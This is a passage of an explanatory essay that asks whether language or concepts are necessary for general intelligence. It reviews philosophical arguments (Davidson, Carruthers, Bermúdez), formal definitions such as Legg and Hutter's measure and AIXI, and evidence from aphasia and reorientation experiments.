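# Is language or conceptual capacity necessary for general intelligence in AI, and what follows for AI risk?

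## What would it mean for language or concepts to be necessary?

General intelligence is the ability to do well, or to learn quickly to do well, across many different kinds of task. Humans have it to a high degree and are the only animals with full languages, and philosophers have long wondered whether the intelligence depends on the language. The question became practically important when engineers set out to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a machine with roughly the range of a human mind. The most versatile AI systems so far, the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learned most of what they can do from human text. Other systems have learned to beat human champions at board games without training on any text.

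Arguments about the dangers of AI depend partly on whether general intelligence requires language. Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, argue that a machine must be able to emulate human dialogue to count as AGI, that no mathematical model can capture human dialogue, and that AGI is therefore impossible. If they are right, the machines of superior general intelligence that some people fear cannot exist. If language is unnecessary, a machine might become both general and dangerous without ever having a thought in a form that people could read. Both "language" and "necessary" have several meanings, and much of the disagreement comes from switching between them.

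### Language, inner codes and concepts

Suppose a crow is in front of a tube with food at the bottom and two sticks nearby. The crow picks the longer stick. A woman watching says it took the long one because the short one wouldn't reach. A programmer then gives a robot the same rule: `if length(stick) >= depth(tube): use(stick)`.

The woman's remark is in a natural language, one that people speak, sign or write. The programmer's line is in a formal language, a designed notation with exact rules, such as logic or program code. The crow produced neither, but something in its brain led it to the long stick. According to the language of thought hypothesis, such inner states are rather like sentences, built from parts by the rules of an inner code that is distinct from any spoken language. If that is true of crows, the crow has a language of thought but no natural language.

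A concept is a reusable unit, mental or computational, that sorts things into kinds and combines with other such units to form thoughts. Conceptual capacity is the ability to form concepts and recombine them freely across situations. The crow would have a concept of "long enough to reach" if it could carry the idea over from sticks to strips of leaf, or combine it with another idea and look for something both long enough to reach and stiff enough to push. A crow that has only learned, over many trials, to peck at the longer of two sticks lacks that concept, but nobody could tell the two crows apart by watching a single choice. The robot's program is in a formal language and even contains the word "length", but if the robot can use length only to compare this stick with this tube, it has hardly any conceptual capacity.

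### Four claims about necessity

Someone who calls language necessary for general intelligence may mean that it is necessary in principle, so that no possible general intelligence could lack it. A weaker claim is that language is necessary in practice, so that no system built with feasible methods, data and computing power will become general without it. Others hold only that language is necessary for human-like intelligence, and allow that very different minds might be general without it. And some who seem to be claiming necessity really mean that language is sufficient for general intelligence, or just helpful in reaching it, which leaves open whether a system could be general without language.

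Suppose that a civilisation with far more resources than ours lets artificial agents compete in a simulated world without words, uses more energy on this than humanity has ever used, and produces an agent that quickly masters any new task. That agent would refute the claim that language is necessary in principle. It would not refute the claim that language is necessary in practice, since nobody on Earth has the resources to use this method. If the agent could not understand promises and jokes, language might still be necessary for human-like intelligence. A chatbot that talked fluently but failed at every unfamiliar puzzle would be evidence against the claim that language is sufficient for general intelligence, but not against any of the claims that it is necessary.

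Landgrebe and Smith's case shows how easy it is to confuse these claims. They say that they are assuming language is necessary, and much of their support for the assumption concerns usefulness. For example, a robot that hauls waste should heed a shouted warning, a machine that processes insurance claims has to understand the documents, and a telephone agent has to hold a conversation. These examples show that a machine needs language to work among people, not that a machine needs language to be general. Pennachin and Goertzel, the AI researchers whom Landgrebe and Smith were answering, had written in 2007 that dialogue was a sufficient but not a necessary criterion for AGI.

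### How the machines learn

A neural network is a large amount of simple arithmetic arranged in layers. Each layer contains many small units, which multiply their inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, add up the results and pass a transformed total to the next layer. Training usually begins with random weights. An algorithm compares the network's output with the desired output, works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. It repeats this many times. Landgrebe and Smith give the example of a spam filter, where the input is an email's sender, subject and text, and the desired output is a person's decision to put it in the spam folder. Training produces what they call a gigantic equation, without anyone writing a rule for recognising spam. They warn that this equation gives wrong answers on data unlike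 its training data.

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. Software first converts words and fragments of words into integers. The network then assigns a probability to every candidate for the next piece, and training raises the probability of the piece that came next. Because the text already contains the correct next piece, developers can use enormous quantities of it without paying anyone to label it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Three Things That LLMs Have Made Us Rethink*, says the model behind ChatGPT-3.5 has 175 billion weights. To write, the model picks a likely next piece, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers also train it further with example answers and reinforcement learning, so that it follows instructions and solves tasks.

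In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives an observation and a numerical reward from its environment, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates this with a game in which someone tosses two 50-cent coins and the player guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess wins both coins. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time, compared with a quarter of the time for zero or two. If the coins are heavily biased, a good player notices after some rounds and changes their guess. The player could learn all this from the coins and the winnings, without an explanation of the rules. The same method can train a game-playing system without any language. It can also train a language model, where the reward may come from a human rater's approval or a check that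 an answer is correct.

### Definitions of general intelligence

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) put language at the centre of his test for machines. He thought it hopeless to settle "Can machines think?" by looking at how people use the words, so he replaced the question with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's part, and the question becomes whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. In the version now known as the Turing test, the interrogator has to tell a machine from a person. Turing also predicted that by about the year 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a forecast,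 not a pass mark.

Language models can now pass some versions of the test. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had interrogators talk for five minutes with a person and a machine at once. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play an introverted, slangy young person, interrogators took it for the human in 73% of games; without that persona, they did so in 36%. Temtsin (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, removed the time limit and tested the older GPT-4, and only one participant misidentified it. It is unclear how much general intelligence the successes reveal, because Jones and Bergen's interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and cited style and conversational flow far more often than knowledge or reasoning when explaining their verdicts.

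Fluent conversation on any subject may be good evidence of general intelligence, but it makes a poor definition. Legg and Hutter report the common complaint that the Turing test measures humanness, because a machine has to hide its speed at arithmetic and fake typing errors to pass. They also recall a judge who mistook a person for a computer because the judge thought no human would know so much about Shakespeare. Defining intelligence by conversation also makes language necessary by definition, so no machine without language could count as a counterexample, whatever it could do.

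Legg and Hutter's own definition leaves language out. They collected definitions from psychologists and distilled them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." This raises the problem of how to tell the agent what its goal is. With people one would just explain, but Legg and Hutter thought a good command of language "too strong an assumption" to make about agents in general, and noted that explanation does not get far even with a dog or a cat. They used a reward signal instead. Their formal measure is

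$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent, which can be any rule that takes the history so far and yields the next action. Each μ is an environment in E, the set of all environments whose behaviour (including any probabilities) a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the total reward that π can expect to collect in μ. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional bit halves the weight 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup>, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about a millionth. The agent's universal intelligence, Υ, is the sum of all the weighted rewards.

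Specialised systems score low on this measure. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores below a crude agent that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, because the crude agent picks up simple regularities in many environments and Deep Blue can only play chess. Landgrebe and Smith object that definitions in terms of goals would make a one-millimetre worm intelligent for managing to reproduce in a compost heap. The measure partly answers this objection, because a worm that copes only with compost would score very low.

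Legg and Hutter's formula has no term for language, but some of the environments it covers may well include people who use language. If a computer can simulate a person who pays for good answers, which Landgrebe and Smith would deny, then that person belongs to E, and an agent that never learned to talk would lose reward there. Legg and Hutter thus treat language as something a general agent can learn, whereas Landgrebe and Smith treat it as a requirement for general intelligence.

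### AIXI, an ideal agent without natural language

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had defined some years earlier. AIXI begins with every environment in E as a hypothesis about where it is, and gives each the prior weight 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup>, so that simpler hypotheses start out more probable. It revises the probabilities with each observation, considers every way the future could unfold under each hypothesis, and takes the action with the greatest expected reward. It starts without English or any other natural language.

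AIXI does depend on a formal language. Each of its hypotheses corresponds to a binary program, and a program's length is defined only relative to a "reference machine" that runs it. Choosing a reference machine is in effect choosing the language in which the hypotheses are written. Legg and Hutter concede that a different choice can change which of two agents counts as more intelligent, though they expect the effect to be small for very capable agents and simple machines. It is less clear whether AIXI has concepts. Each program is a complete account of a world, and the definition of AIXI does not require different programs to share any parts. But short programs tend to reuse their own parts, because repetition takes more bits, so something like concepts may well occur inside the better hypotheses.

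For anyone who accepts Legg and Hutter's definition, AIXI is a strong reason to doubt that natural language is necessary in principle. It has little bearing on whether language is necessary in practice, because no computer can run it. No algorithm can calculate K for every environment, and even if K were known, searching through all possible futures would take far too long. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, had to use an approximation to get a usable test. The definition is also disputed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the breadth of environments but rejects basing the weights on Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

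### Intelligence as efficient learning

AIXI has unlimited computation, and Legg and Hutter did not want to penalise an agent for the resources it uses. They remark that if a rat could learn and solve problems like a person, its smaller brain would not make it more intelligent than the person. The AI researcher François Chollet instead considers what a system needed to become skilled. ARC Prize, which runs his benchmark, quotes his definition of intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills across a range of tasks, given its priors, its experience and the "generalization difficulty" of the tasks. Priors are what is built into the system before it starts, and experience is the data or practice it then receives. Generalization difficulty is, roughly, how far the new tasks depart from anything the system was prepared for. By this definition, if two systems become equally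 good at the same unfamiliar tasks, the one that had less built in and practised less is more intelligent. The definition accounts for priors and experience because a developer with unlimited training data can train a system to almost any level of skill without making it better at dealing with novelty.

Chollet's definition does not mention language either, and his ARC benchmarks use abstract visual puzzles and, lately, small interactive games. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the worry that a definition tied this closely to one class of puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles rather than general intelligence. The definition still affects how we should judge language models, because it treats the billions of pages of human text they train on as experience and gives less credit for skills that took more experience to gain. A language-free system that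 reached the same skills from a few hours of practice would be far more intelligent by this definition. If nobody can build one, that is evidence that language is necessary in practice.

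## Why have some philosophers held that thinking requires language?

Some philosophers have held that a creature without language has no beliefs, and that choosing actions well is different from thinking. They would apply this distinction to AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, which would choose its actions extremely well without starting from any natural language. Donald Davidson gave the best-known argument that beliefs require language in "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982). Other philosophers rejected this view but argued that particular kinds of thinking depend on language. Peter Carruthers, in *The cognitive functions of language* (2002), held that people need language to combine information from separate parts of the mind. José Luis Bermúdez, in *Thinking Without Words* (2003), held that a thinker needs language to think about its own thoughts.

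### Davidson on belief

Davidson's argument concerns propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing, hoping or fearing that something is the case. He accepted that animals perceive and learn, but denied that they have beliefs.

One of Davidson's examples comes from the philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat towards an oak. The cat swerves and runs up a nearby maple, but the dog doesn't see this and barks up at the oak. Most people would say the dog believes that the cat went up the oak. Davidson asked exactly which belief this is. If the oak is also the oldest tree in the garden, does the dog believe that the cat went up the oldest tree in the garden? A person might believe one and not the other, and we could find out by asking, but it is hard to see what would settle the question for a dog. Believing that something is an oak also seems to involve other beliefs, such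 as that oaks are trees and that trees grow, and it is doubtful that the dog has these.

The example shows that English sentences fit a dog's thoughts badly. It doesn't follow that the dog has no thoughts, since it may sort the world in ways English has no words for. Adina Roskies points out in *Davidson on Believers* (2015) that even if beliefs and sentences both have definite contents, beliefs need language only if nothing else can have definite content, and Davidson never shows this. If Jerry Fodor is right that animals think in an inner language of thought, that inner language could give the dog's belief a definite content without speech.

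Davidson relied more on a different argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A creature that has beliefs must have the concept of belief.
2. A creature that has the concept of belief must grasp the contrast between true and false, that is, between how things are and how it takes them to be.
3. Only a creature that interprets the speech of others can grasp this contrast.
4. Therefore a creature without language has no beliefs.

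Davidson used the example of surprise to support the claim that having beliefs requires having the concept of belief. Suppose a man believes there is a coin in his pocket, then empties the pocket and finds none. Davidson thought the man could be surprised only if he noticed that his belief was false, which requires a belief about a belief. He used what he called triangulation to support the further claim that having the concept of belief requires language. Two people respond to the same cup and to each other's remarks about it. When their remarks conflict, at least one of them must be wrong, and this gives each of them the idea that the cup is a certain way regardless of what anyone thinks.

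Roskies sees no reason why triangulation needs words, because two creatures can respond to each other and to the same object by acting together. She also doubts that triangulation could produce the idea of an objective world, because each creature would already have to regard the other as part of that world before it could learn anything from the other's disagreement.

The argument from surprise is weaker, because infants and monkeys also appear to be surprised. In an experiment by Karen Wynn, five-month-old infants saw one toy go behind a screen, and then a second. When the screen came down, they looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Monkeys also look longer when something violates their expectations. If surprise proves that a creature has the concept of belief, then creatures can have that concept without language.

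Davidson's defenders could say that these infants merely register a mismatch and are not surprised in his sense, but then it is unclear why having beliefs should require more than registering mismatches. Suppose the dog sniffs the oak, finds no scent of cat, and trots over to the maple. To correct its mistake, it needs an inner state that represents where the cat is, a sense of smell that can conflict with that state, and a tendency to trust its nose when they conflict. It doesn't also need to think "my belief was false". A neural network in training corrects its errors too, and few people think it needs a concept of error to do so.

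A defender of Davidson might say the neural network proves that correcting errors is too easy to count as having beliefs. Belief probably does require something more, but that could be the ability to use the same information for many purposes, or to combine it with other information. Davidson needs a reason why it has to be the concept of belief, and young children are evidence against him. Two- and three-year-olds say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", yet most psychologists find that children fail the standard false-belief test until they are about four. In a typical version, a child watches a character put a toy in one place and leave. Someone then moves the toy, and the child has to say where the character will look for it. If having the concept of belief requires passing this test, then talkative three-year-olds have beliefs without having the concept. Some researchers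 think the standard test is too hard, and that looking times show an understanding of false belief at 15 months. If they are right, children acquire the concept when they have very little language. Roskies argues that both possibilities count against Davidson, though she admits that the infants may grasp something less than belief.

Carruthers rejects Davidson's whole approach. He thinks Davidson moves from the fact that we cannot work out exactly what a speechless creature thinks to the conclusion that it does not think. If thoughts are real brain states that cause behaviour, a dog may have a definite thought that we cannot report.

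### Carruthers on joining the parts of the mind

Carruthers assumes that the mind contains many modules, specialised systems that each deal with one subject. His argument can be set out like this:

1. Human minds contain separate modules for subjects such as the shape of the surroundings, the properties of objects and the thoughts of other people.
2. People can form single thoughts that combine the results of several modules.
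3. In human beings, only the language faculty receives results from all these modules and can combine them.
4. Therefore people need language to form thoughts that combine subjects.

Carruthers singles out language because it exchanges information with the modules in both directions. For us to talk about shapes and colours, the part of the brain that produces speech has to receive information about both, and the part that understands speech has to pass information back. Vision, on his account, sends information to the modules but gets none from them. Grammar then allows results from different modules to be combined. Suppose one module's result becomes the sentence "The food is to the right of the long wall", and another's becomes "The long wall is blue". Because English allows extra adjectives, the language faculty can build "The food is to the right of the long blue wall". When someone says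 this silently to themselves, the modules receive the combined sentence as if it had been spoken aloud, and can draw inferences from it. He thinks the joining can also happen unconsciously, in sentences that have words and grammar but no imagined sound.

The language faculty can join the two sentences correctly only if something has established that they are about the same wall. Carruthers says that current perception or recent memory does this. But if perception or memory can already connect a wall's position with its colour, much of the joining has happened before any sentence is formed.

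Carruthers draws some of his support from archaeology. Early humans made sophisticated stone tools and hunted successfully, but according to the archaeologist Steven Mithen they did not make different weapons for different prey, or use bone and antler for tools. Both practices appeared with modern humans, at about the time Carruthers thinks fully developed language appeared. Carruthers calls most of this evidence circumstantial, and puts more weight on experiments about how people orient themselves.

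### The reorientation experiments

Ken Cheng devised the basic task for rats in 1986. A rat learned that there was food in one corner of a rectangular box. Cheng then took the rat out, disoriented it and put it back. Diagonally opposite corners of a rectangle have the same shape. Both may have a long wall on the left and a short wall on the right. The rats searched these two corners about equally, even though smells, patterns and the brightness of the walls showed which was the correct one.

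Linda Hermer and Elizabeth Spelke later found that children aged 18 to 24 months did the same in a room with one blue wall, while adults went to the correct corner. In children aged five to seven, success was associated with producing phrases such as "left of the orange one", but not with age, nonverbal IQ or vocabulary size.

Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Katsnelson (1999), in *Sources of Flexibility in Human Cognition*, tested whether adults need language for the task by keeping their language faculty busy. Sixteen students went one at a time into a white chamber, 1.92 by 1.23 metres, with blue cloth covering one of the short walls. Each student watched someone hide a ring of keys in a corner, then closed their eyes and made at least ten full turns while the experimenter walked around them. The student then opened their eyes and pointed to where they thought the keys were. During the first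 four trials, the students also did verbal shadowing, which meant repeating a recording of newspaper articles aloud, word by word, as they heard it. They then did four trials without shadowing, followed by four more in the chamber without the blue wall.

When the students were not shadowing, they used the blue wall and were very accurate. When they were shadowing, they still preferred the two corners with the right shape, but chose between them as if all the walls were white. A student who ignored colour would point to a corner of the right colour half the time, and the shadowing students did not reliably do better. If shadowing had no effect, a gap this large between the two conditions would turn up less than once in a thousand such experiments (p < .001).

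Repeating speech takes up attention as well as language, so the researchers asked other students to reproduce a changing rhythm of hand claps instead. These students used the blue wall normally. To check that the rhythm task was hard enough, the researchers had 15 more students look for a letter L among Ts while shadowing either speech or rhythm. The speech group was slightly faster and more accurate, though not significantly so, which suggests that shadowing speech was no more demanding than shadowing rhythm. But each version of the task had only five students, so the check could easily have missed a real difference. In further experiments, people shadowing speech could remember colours and shapes separately but failed to combine them.

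Another weakness of the first experiment is that every student did the shadowing trials first, so some of the later improvement may have come from practice. Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues reply that the order of the rooms made no difference in an earlier study, but that study did not involve shadowing.

### Later evidence from people and animals

Later researchers had trouble getting the same result. *Spatial reorientation*, by Hupbach, Hardt and colleagues, compared the effects of repeating speech (verbal shadowing) with those of a spatial task. *Is language necessary for human spatial reorientation?*, by Ratliff and Newcombe (2008), re-examined the evidence from people doing two tasks at once. Both teams found that repeating speech had a weaker effect than in the original experiments, or no significant effect. They also found that spatial tasks without words could disrupt reorientation,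 so the original students may simply have been doing too much at once.

In *Dual-Task Interference in Spatial Reorientation*, adults did worse at reorienting themselves while repeating speech, but only when the instructions were unclear and there was distracting visual information. They did about equally well whether they repeated prose or meaningless syllables. This is a problem for Carruthers's view that grammar combines geometric and landmark information, because repeating meaningless syllables should leave grammar free and so interfere less than repeating prose.

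Animals are a problem for Carruthers's reading too. Chicks and monkeys can find the correct corner using both shape and a landmark. He replies that they may use the two kinds of information one after the other, first going to the landmark and then using shape to pick a corner, without having a thought that combines them. The reply is reasonable, but it weakens his own evidence, because a student might find the corner the same way. The student's success would then no longer show that language had combined the two kinds of information.

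More four-year-olds succeed when the room is 8 by 12 feet than when it is the original 4 by 6 feet. Carruthers suggests that having to walk further gives children time to reflect, and that the ones who succeed are just beginning to master the necessary phrases. His explanation could be tested, but a simpler one is that a distant wall is a more useful landmark than a near one.

Duval (2024) reports in *In defense of language-independent flexibility* that Carruthers himself has since abandoned the argument. Duval thinks that brain research on rodents and humans supports the opposite view, that the systems for shape and for landmarks send their results to another system, which combines them without language. *Language' role in enabling abstract, logical thought* (2003) adds that people can put a thought into words and still fail to connect what they know about its different subjects.

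There is still some evidence that language helps. Hyde (2010) describes a person without a full language who was proficient with number words but lacked many spatial terms, and concludes that language is important for combining representations of space. A single case leaves other explanations open. Carruthers also cites an experiment in which Spelke and Sanna Tsivkin taught new facts to students who spoke Russian and English. The students recalled exact numbers better in the language they had learned them in, but recalled approximate numbers equally well in both. So people may well use words to store exact numbers, but this doesn't show that all combined thoughts are in words.

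Even if Carruthers had been right about people, a machine's designer could avoid the problem. He says that he is describing how human minds happen to work, and that joining modules together does not logically require grammar. If a robot has one program that measures walls and another that identifies colours, its designer can send both results to the same planning program. Eran Asoulin, in *Language as an instrument of thought* (2016), defends a related view, also about people. He accepts that animals think in complex ways without language, but argues that the mechanisms underlying human language let people freely recombine parts of thoughts to make new ones, which animals seem unable to do. The philosopher Gareth Evans made this kind of recombination a condition for having concepts at all.

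### Bermúdez on thoughts about thoughts

Bermúdez agrees that animals and infants can have beliefs and can reason about what to do. He argues that they cannot think about thoughts. Suppose a woman believes that her bus leaves at six, because she read it on a timetable. She then wonders whether the timetable is out of date, decides that it may be, and becomes less sure about the bus. A dog that waits at the same stop every evening might stop going once the bus no longer came, but according to Bermúdez it could not ask whether it had good reason to expect the bus. In outline, he argues:

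1. To evaluate a thought, a thinker has to hold it in mind as an object of attention.
2. To do this, the thinker needs something that carries the thought, that the thinker can be aware of, and whose structure shows how the thought is related to others.
3. Mental images and maps lack the right structure, and people are not aware of the sentences of any inner language of thought.
4. Only sentences of a public language meet both conditions.
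5. Therefore thinking about thoughts requires a public language.

Thinking plausibly requires structure. A mental picture of a bus at a stop doesn't show whether the thought is that the bus is there, will be there, or should have been there. A sentence makes this clear, and it stays the same while one considers it. Carruthers describes a similar idea from the philosopher Andy Clark, who points out that writing a thought down reduces the load on memory and turns the thought into an object that one can return to and examine.

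The weak step is the claim that the thinker needs a public language. Roskies suggests that symbols might bring some of the same benefits to a creature without a full language. She cites an experiment in which chimpanzees had to match pairs of objects by the relation between them, so that one pair of identical objects went with another. Chimpanzees without symbol training failed, but those that had learned to associate symbols with "same" and "different" succeeded. The task involves thinking about relations between relations, not about one's own beliefs, so the result is only suggestive. But it shows that a few symbols can make a new kind of thinking possible without the rest of a language.

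A computer program has another option. Suppose a travel-planning program stores this record:

`departure = 18:00; source = timetable_2024; confidence = 0.9`

Another part of the program checks the age of every source, finds that this timetable has expired, reduces the confidence to 0.4 and looks for a newer timetable. It also finds every plan that relied on the departure time and marks it for revision. The record doesn't change while the program examines it, and its structure shows both what the program has assumed and why. The program needs a formal language but not a natural one, because it would work just as well if the English names in the record were replaced with `x1`, `x2` and `x3`.

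Bermúdez could object that the program is not aware of its records and so does not think about them as the woman thinks about her belief. He may be right, but whether a system is aware is a different question from whether it can detect and repair its own mistakes. On a definition of general intelligence like Legg and Hutter's, what counts is that the program stops relying on bad timetables. Someone who insists on awareness would also have to explain why a machine could be aware of English sentences but not of its other records.

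The comparison does not refute all of Bermúdez's argument. The record, like a sentence, has separate parts with fixed roles, so any system that examines its own beliefs may need some structured code. The program also handles only the questions its designer anticipated. The woman can ask whether the bus company is lying, whether she misread the timetable or whether she is too anxious about being late, and a designer would have to find a format flexible enough for all these questions. English is already flexible enough, which is a good reason to use it, but this does not show that no other format could work.

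### What the arguments would prove about general intelligence

If Davidson's argument succeeded, language would be necessary in principle for anything, including an animal or a machine, to have beliefs. It would be necessary for general intelligence only if general intelligence requires beliefs in his demanding sense. Someone who defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals can deny that it requires such beliefs, and say that a machine with no language or beliefs might be dangerously good at achieving the goals it was built for.

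Carruthers's argument would at most show that language is necessary for human-like intelligence, and only if being human-like includes having separate modules that language joins. A machine could give the same answers as a person but have a quite different internal structure.

If Bermúdez is right, thinking about thoughts requires language in principle. General intelligence would then require language too, if no agent could be general without examining its own beliefs. But if his argument rules out only the images, maps and inner codes that humans have as alternatives to sentences, it shows only that human-like reflection needs language.

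If language were necessary in principle, it would also be necessary in practice, since engineers cannot build what is impossible. But the three arguments give no separate reason to think language is necessary in practice, because they don't address what machines can learn from different kinds of data with the computing power people can afford.

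## How well do people and animals reason without language?

Davidson, Carruthers and Bermúdez argued mainly from what thinking must involve or how minds are probably structured. Psychologists have also tested how well people reason when they have lost their language or never had one. The results are easy to overinterpret, because most of these people learned a language before they lost it.

Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) argue in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* that people use language mainly to communicate their thoughts and don't need it to think. If some kind of thinking required language, the brain's language areas would be active during it, and people who lost their language would lose that kind of thinking too. Fedorenko and her colleagues report that no kind of thinking tested so far meets either condition.

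### The brain's language network

Researchers find a person's language areas by scanning the brain while the person reads or hears sentences, and again while they read or hear strings of made-up words such as "blunker". The areas that respond more to the sentences lie mostly in the frontal and temporal lobes of the left hemisphere. They respond to speech, writing and sign language, and are active when a person understands or produces a sentence. They also respond more to sentences than to lists of unconnected words, and more to real words than to made-up ones, so they seem to process both grammar and word meanings. If people combined their thoughts using English sentences, as Carruthers proposed, these areas should be active when they do so.

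The researchers then give the same person a task without words. Fedorenko and colleagues report that the language network is largely inactive while people do arithmetic, solve problems in formal logic, hold information in working memory or figure out what a computer program does. Other brain areas do this work, some right beside the language areas. One group, called the multiple demand network, becomes active for many kinds of difficult task, including unfamiliar puzzles, but not for language.

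*The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* reports that the language network is active when people make judgements about events in pictures, but that two people with extensive damage to it could still do the task. So activity in the network doesn't prove that a task needs language.

Fedorenko and colleagues also point out that people with Down syndrome or Williams syndrome often have nearly typical language but some intellectual disability. This is evidence that language is not sufficient for general intelligence.

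They also argue from the way languages are built. Common words tend to be short, which saves effort, and most words have several meanings. Noam Chomsky took this ambiguity as a sign that language is primarily for thinking, since ambiguous signals should hinder communication. Fedorenko and colleagues reply that our thoughts don't seem ambiguous to us, and that ambiguity lets speakers reuse short words and leave out what the listener already knows. Watumull responds in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool* that language creates thoughts, and that people use it primarily to communicate with themselves. The design of languages can't settle this, because even if language evolved for communication, it may since have become indispensable for some kinds of thinking.

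### Arithmetic after the loss of grammar

People with aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, most often from a stroke, provide more direct evidence. In *Agrammatic but numerate* (2005), Varley, Klessinger and colleagues tested three men in their fifties with severe aphasia and extensive left-hemisphere damage.

The men could no longer use grammar. When they heard "The man killed the lion" and had to choose between a picture of that and one of the lion killing the man, they did no better than guessing. The researchers then gave them sums with a similar structure. For example, 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 have the same parts in a different order, and only someone who takes account of the order will get both right. Sums with brackets test whether a person can treat one part of a sum as being inside another. Someone who works through 36 ÷ (3 × 2) from left to right gets 24 instead of 6.

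| Test | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching spoken words to pictures (out of 66) | 60 | 61 | 60 |
| Naming pictures aloud (out of 60) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Understanding spoken sentences like the one about the lion (out of 100; guessing gives 50) | 49 | 32 | 38 |
| Addition (out of 20) | 19 | 16 | 20 |
| Subtraction (out of 20) | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Multiplication (out of 20) | 19 | 13 | 17 |
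| Division (out of 20) | 19 | 11 | 16 |
| Subtraction in both orders (out of 40) | 40 | 35 | 37 |
| Sums with brackets (out of 64) | 45 | 52 | 43 |

The men made many mistakes with brackets, but few came from ignoring them (four for S.A., one for S.O. and two for P.R.). In another test, they had to write a number between two whole numbers and then keep making it larger without reaching the upper one. S.O. wrote 2.9, 2.99, 2.995, 2.997 and 2.999, and then kept adding digits. He and S.A. rarely made mistakes, but P.R. got only 19 out of 30 right.

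The men were probably not silently turning the sums into words, because two of them were bad at number words. When S.A. heard a number between 20 and 100, he matched it to the right digits only 46 per cent of the time. Yet he got 19 out of 20 additions right, which he could hardly have done if he had been calculating in words.

So people can do arithmetic without the grammar of a natural language. The men did rely on a formal language, the notation of digits, signs and brackets, and all three could still read small numbers perfectly in digits. They had learned arithmetic long before they became ill, and S.O. had been a university professor with advanced mathematical skills. Varley and colleagues accept that number words and grammar may help children learn arithmetic, but they note that mathematical ability can also be separate from language ability in people whose language problems began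 in childhood.

Much of this evidence comes from very few people. The two patients who judged pictured events without a working language network were almost certainly two of Varley's men, because they were also called S.A. and P.R. and had the same scores for writing the names of pictures.

### Patients who reason badly

*How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten, 2025) argues that Fedorenko and colleagues greatly underestimate what language does for thought. Its evidence includes patients with aphasia who did badly on puzzles that involve no words.

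In *Is Relational Reasoning Dependent on Language?*, Baldo, Bunge and colleagues (2010) gave visual puzzles called Raven's matrices to 107 people who had had strokes in the left hemisphere. Each puzzle has a gap and six pieces to choose from. Some puzzles only require matching the surrounding pattern. Others require combining relations. If the shapes get larger from left to right and darker from top to bottom, the missing shape in the bottom right corner must be both large and dark. People with aphasia, a language impairment, solved 90.6 per cent of the matching puzzles, compared with 97.4 per cent for people without it. On the relational puzzles, they solved only 44.1 per cent, compared with 73.1 per cent. The gap was still larger on relational puzzles after the researchers adjusted for age, schooling, time since the stroke and the amount of brain damage.

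Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, found a similar difference in a card-sorting test. Patients are told "correct" or "incorrect" after each card and have to work out whether to sort by colour, shape or number. The rule then changes without warning. The 46 people with aphasia mastered an average of 2.6 of the six rules in the sequence, and the 35 without it averaged 4.4. The seven people with the types of aphasia that most damage comprehension mastered at most one rule.

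These results could have a simpler cause, because a large stroke can damage both language areas and neighbouring areas for reasoning, as the entry on aphasia in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes. In the card-sorting study, the damage averaged 126 cubic centimetres in people with aphasia and 35 in people without it. The researchers adjusted for the size of the damage, but this doesn't remove the effects of its location. In the earlier study, Baldo and colleagues admit that relational puzzles may depend on brain networks that only overlap with those for language.

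Another comparison in the 2015 study is less convincing. Some patients were asked to arrange pictures to tell a story and to spot what was missing from a drawing. On the story task, people with aphasia scored 34.8 per cent and people without it 60.8 per cent, a significant difference after adjustments. On the missing-part task, they scored 49.0 and 68.5 per cent, which was not a significant difference. Baldo and colleagues take this to suggest that aphasia harms reasoning in particular. But the two gaps are not very different, and by the published norms for each test, more of the people with aphasia were significantly impaired at spotting missing parts (18.9 per cent) than at ordering stories (13.5 per cent).

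One patient who reasons well without language would show that reasoning doesn't need it, however many other patients reason badly. Baldo and colleagues would not count Varley's men as such patients, because people who have lost mainly grammar often still understand single words and may still be able to talk to themselves. A better test, in their view, is someone who can neither understand nor produce meaningful language. They searched their records for people like this who reasoned well, and found nobody who had done well at card sorting. On the story task, though, one person with Wernicke's aphasia, which severely damages comprehension, scored 70 per cent, better than the average for patients without aphasia. Baldo and colleagues conclude that language supports complex reasoning but is not indispensable to it.

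### Exact numbers without number words

The evidence is clearer that language extends what people can do with numbers. Coppola, Spaepen and Goldin-Meadow (2013) describe two ways of representing number that humans share with other animals. One tracks up to three things exactly. The other estimates larger quantities, so a person can see at a glance that 20 birds are more than 10, but not that 11 are more than 10.

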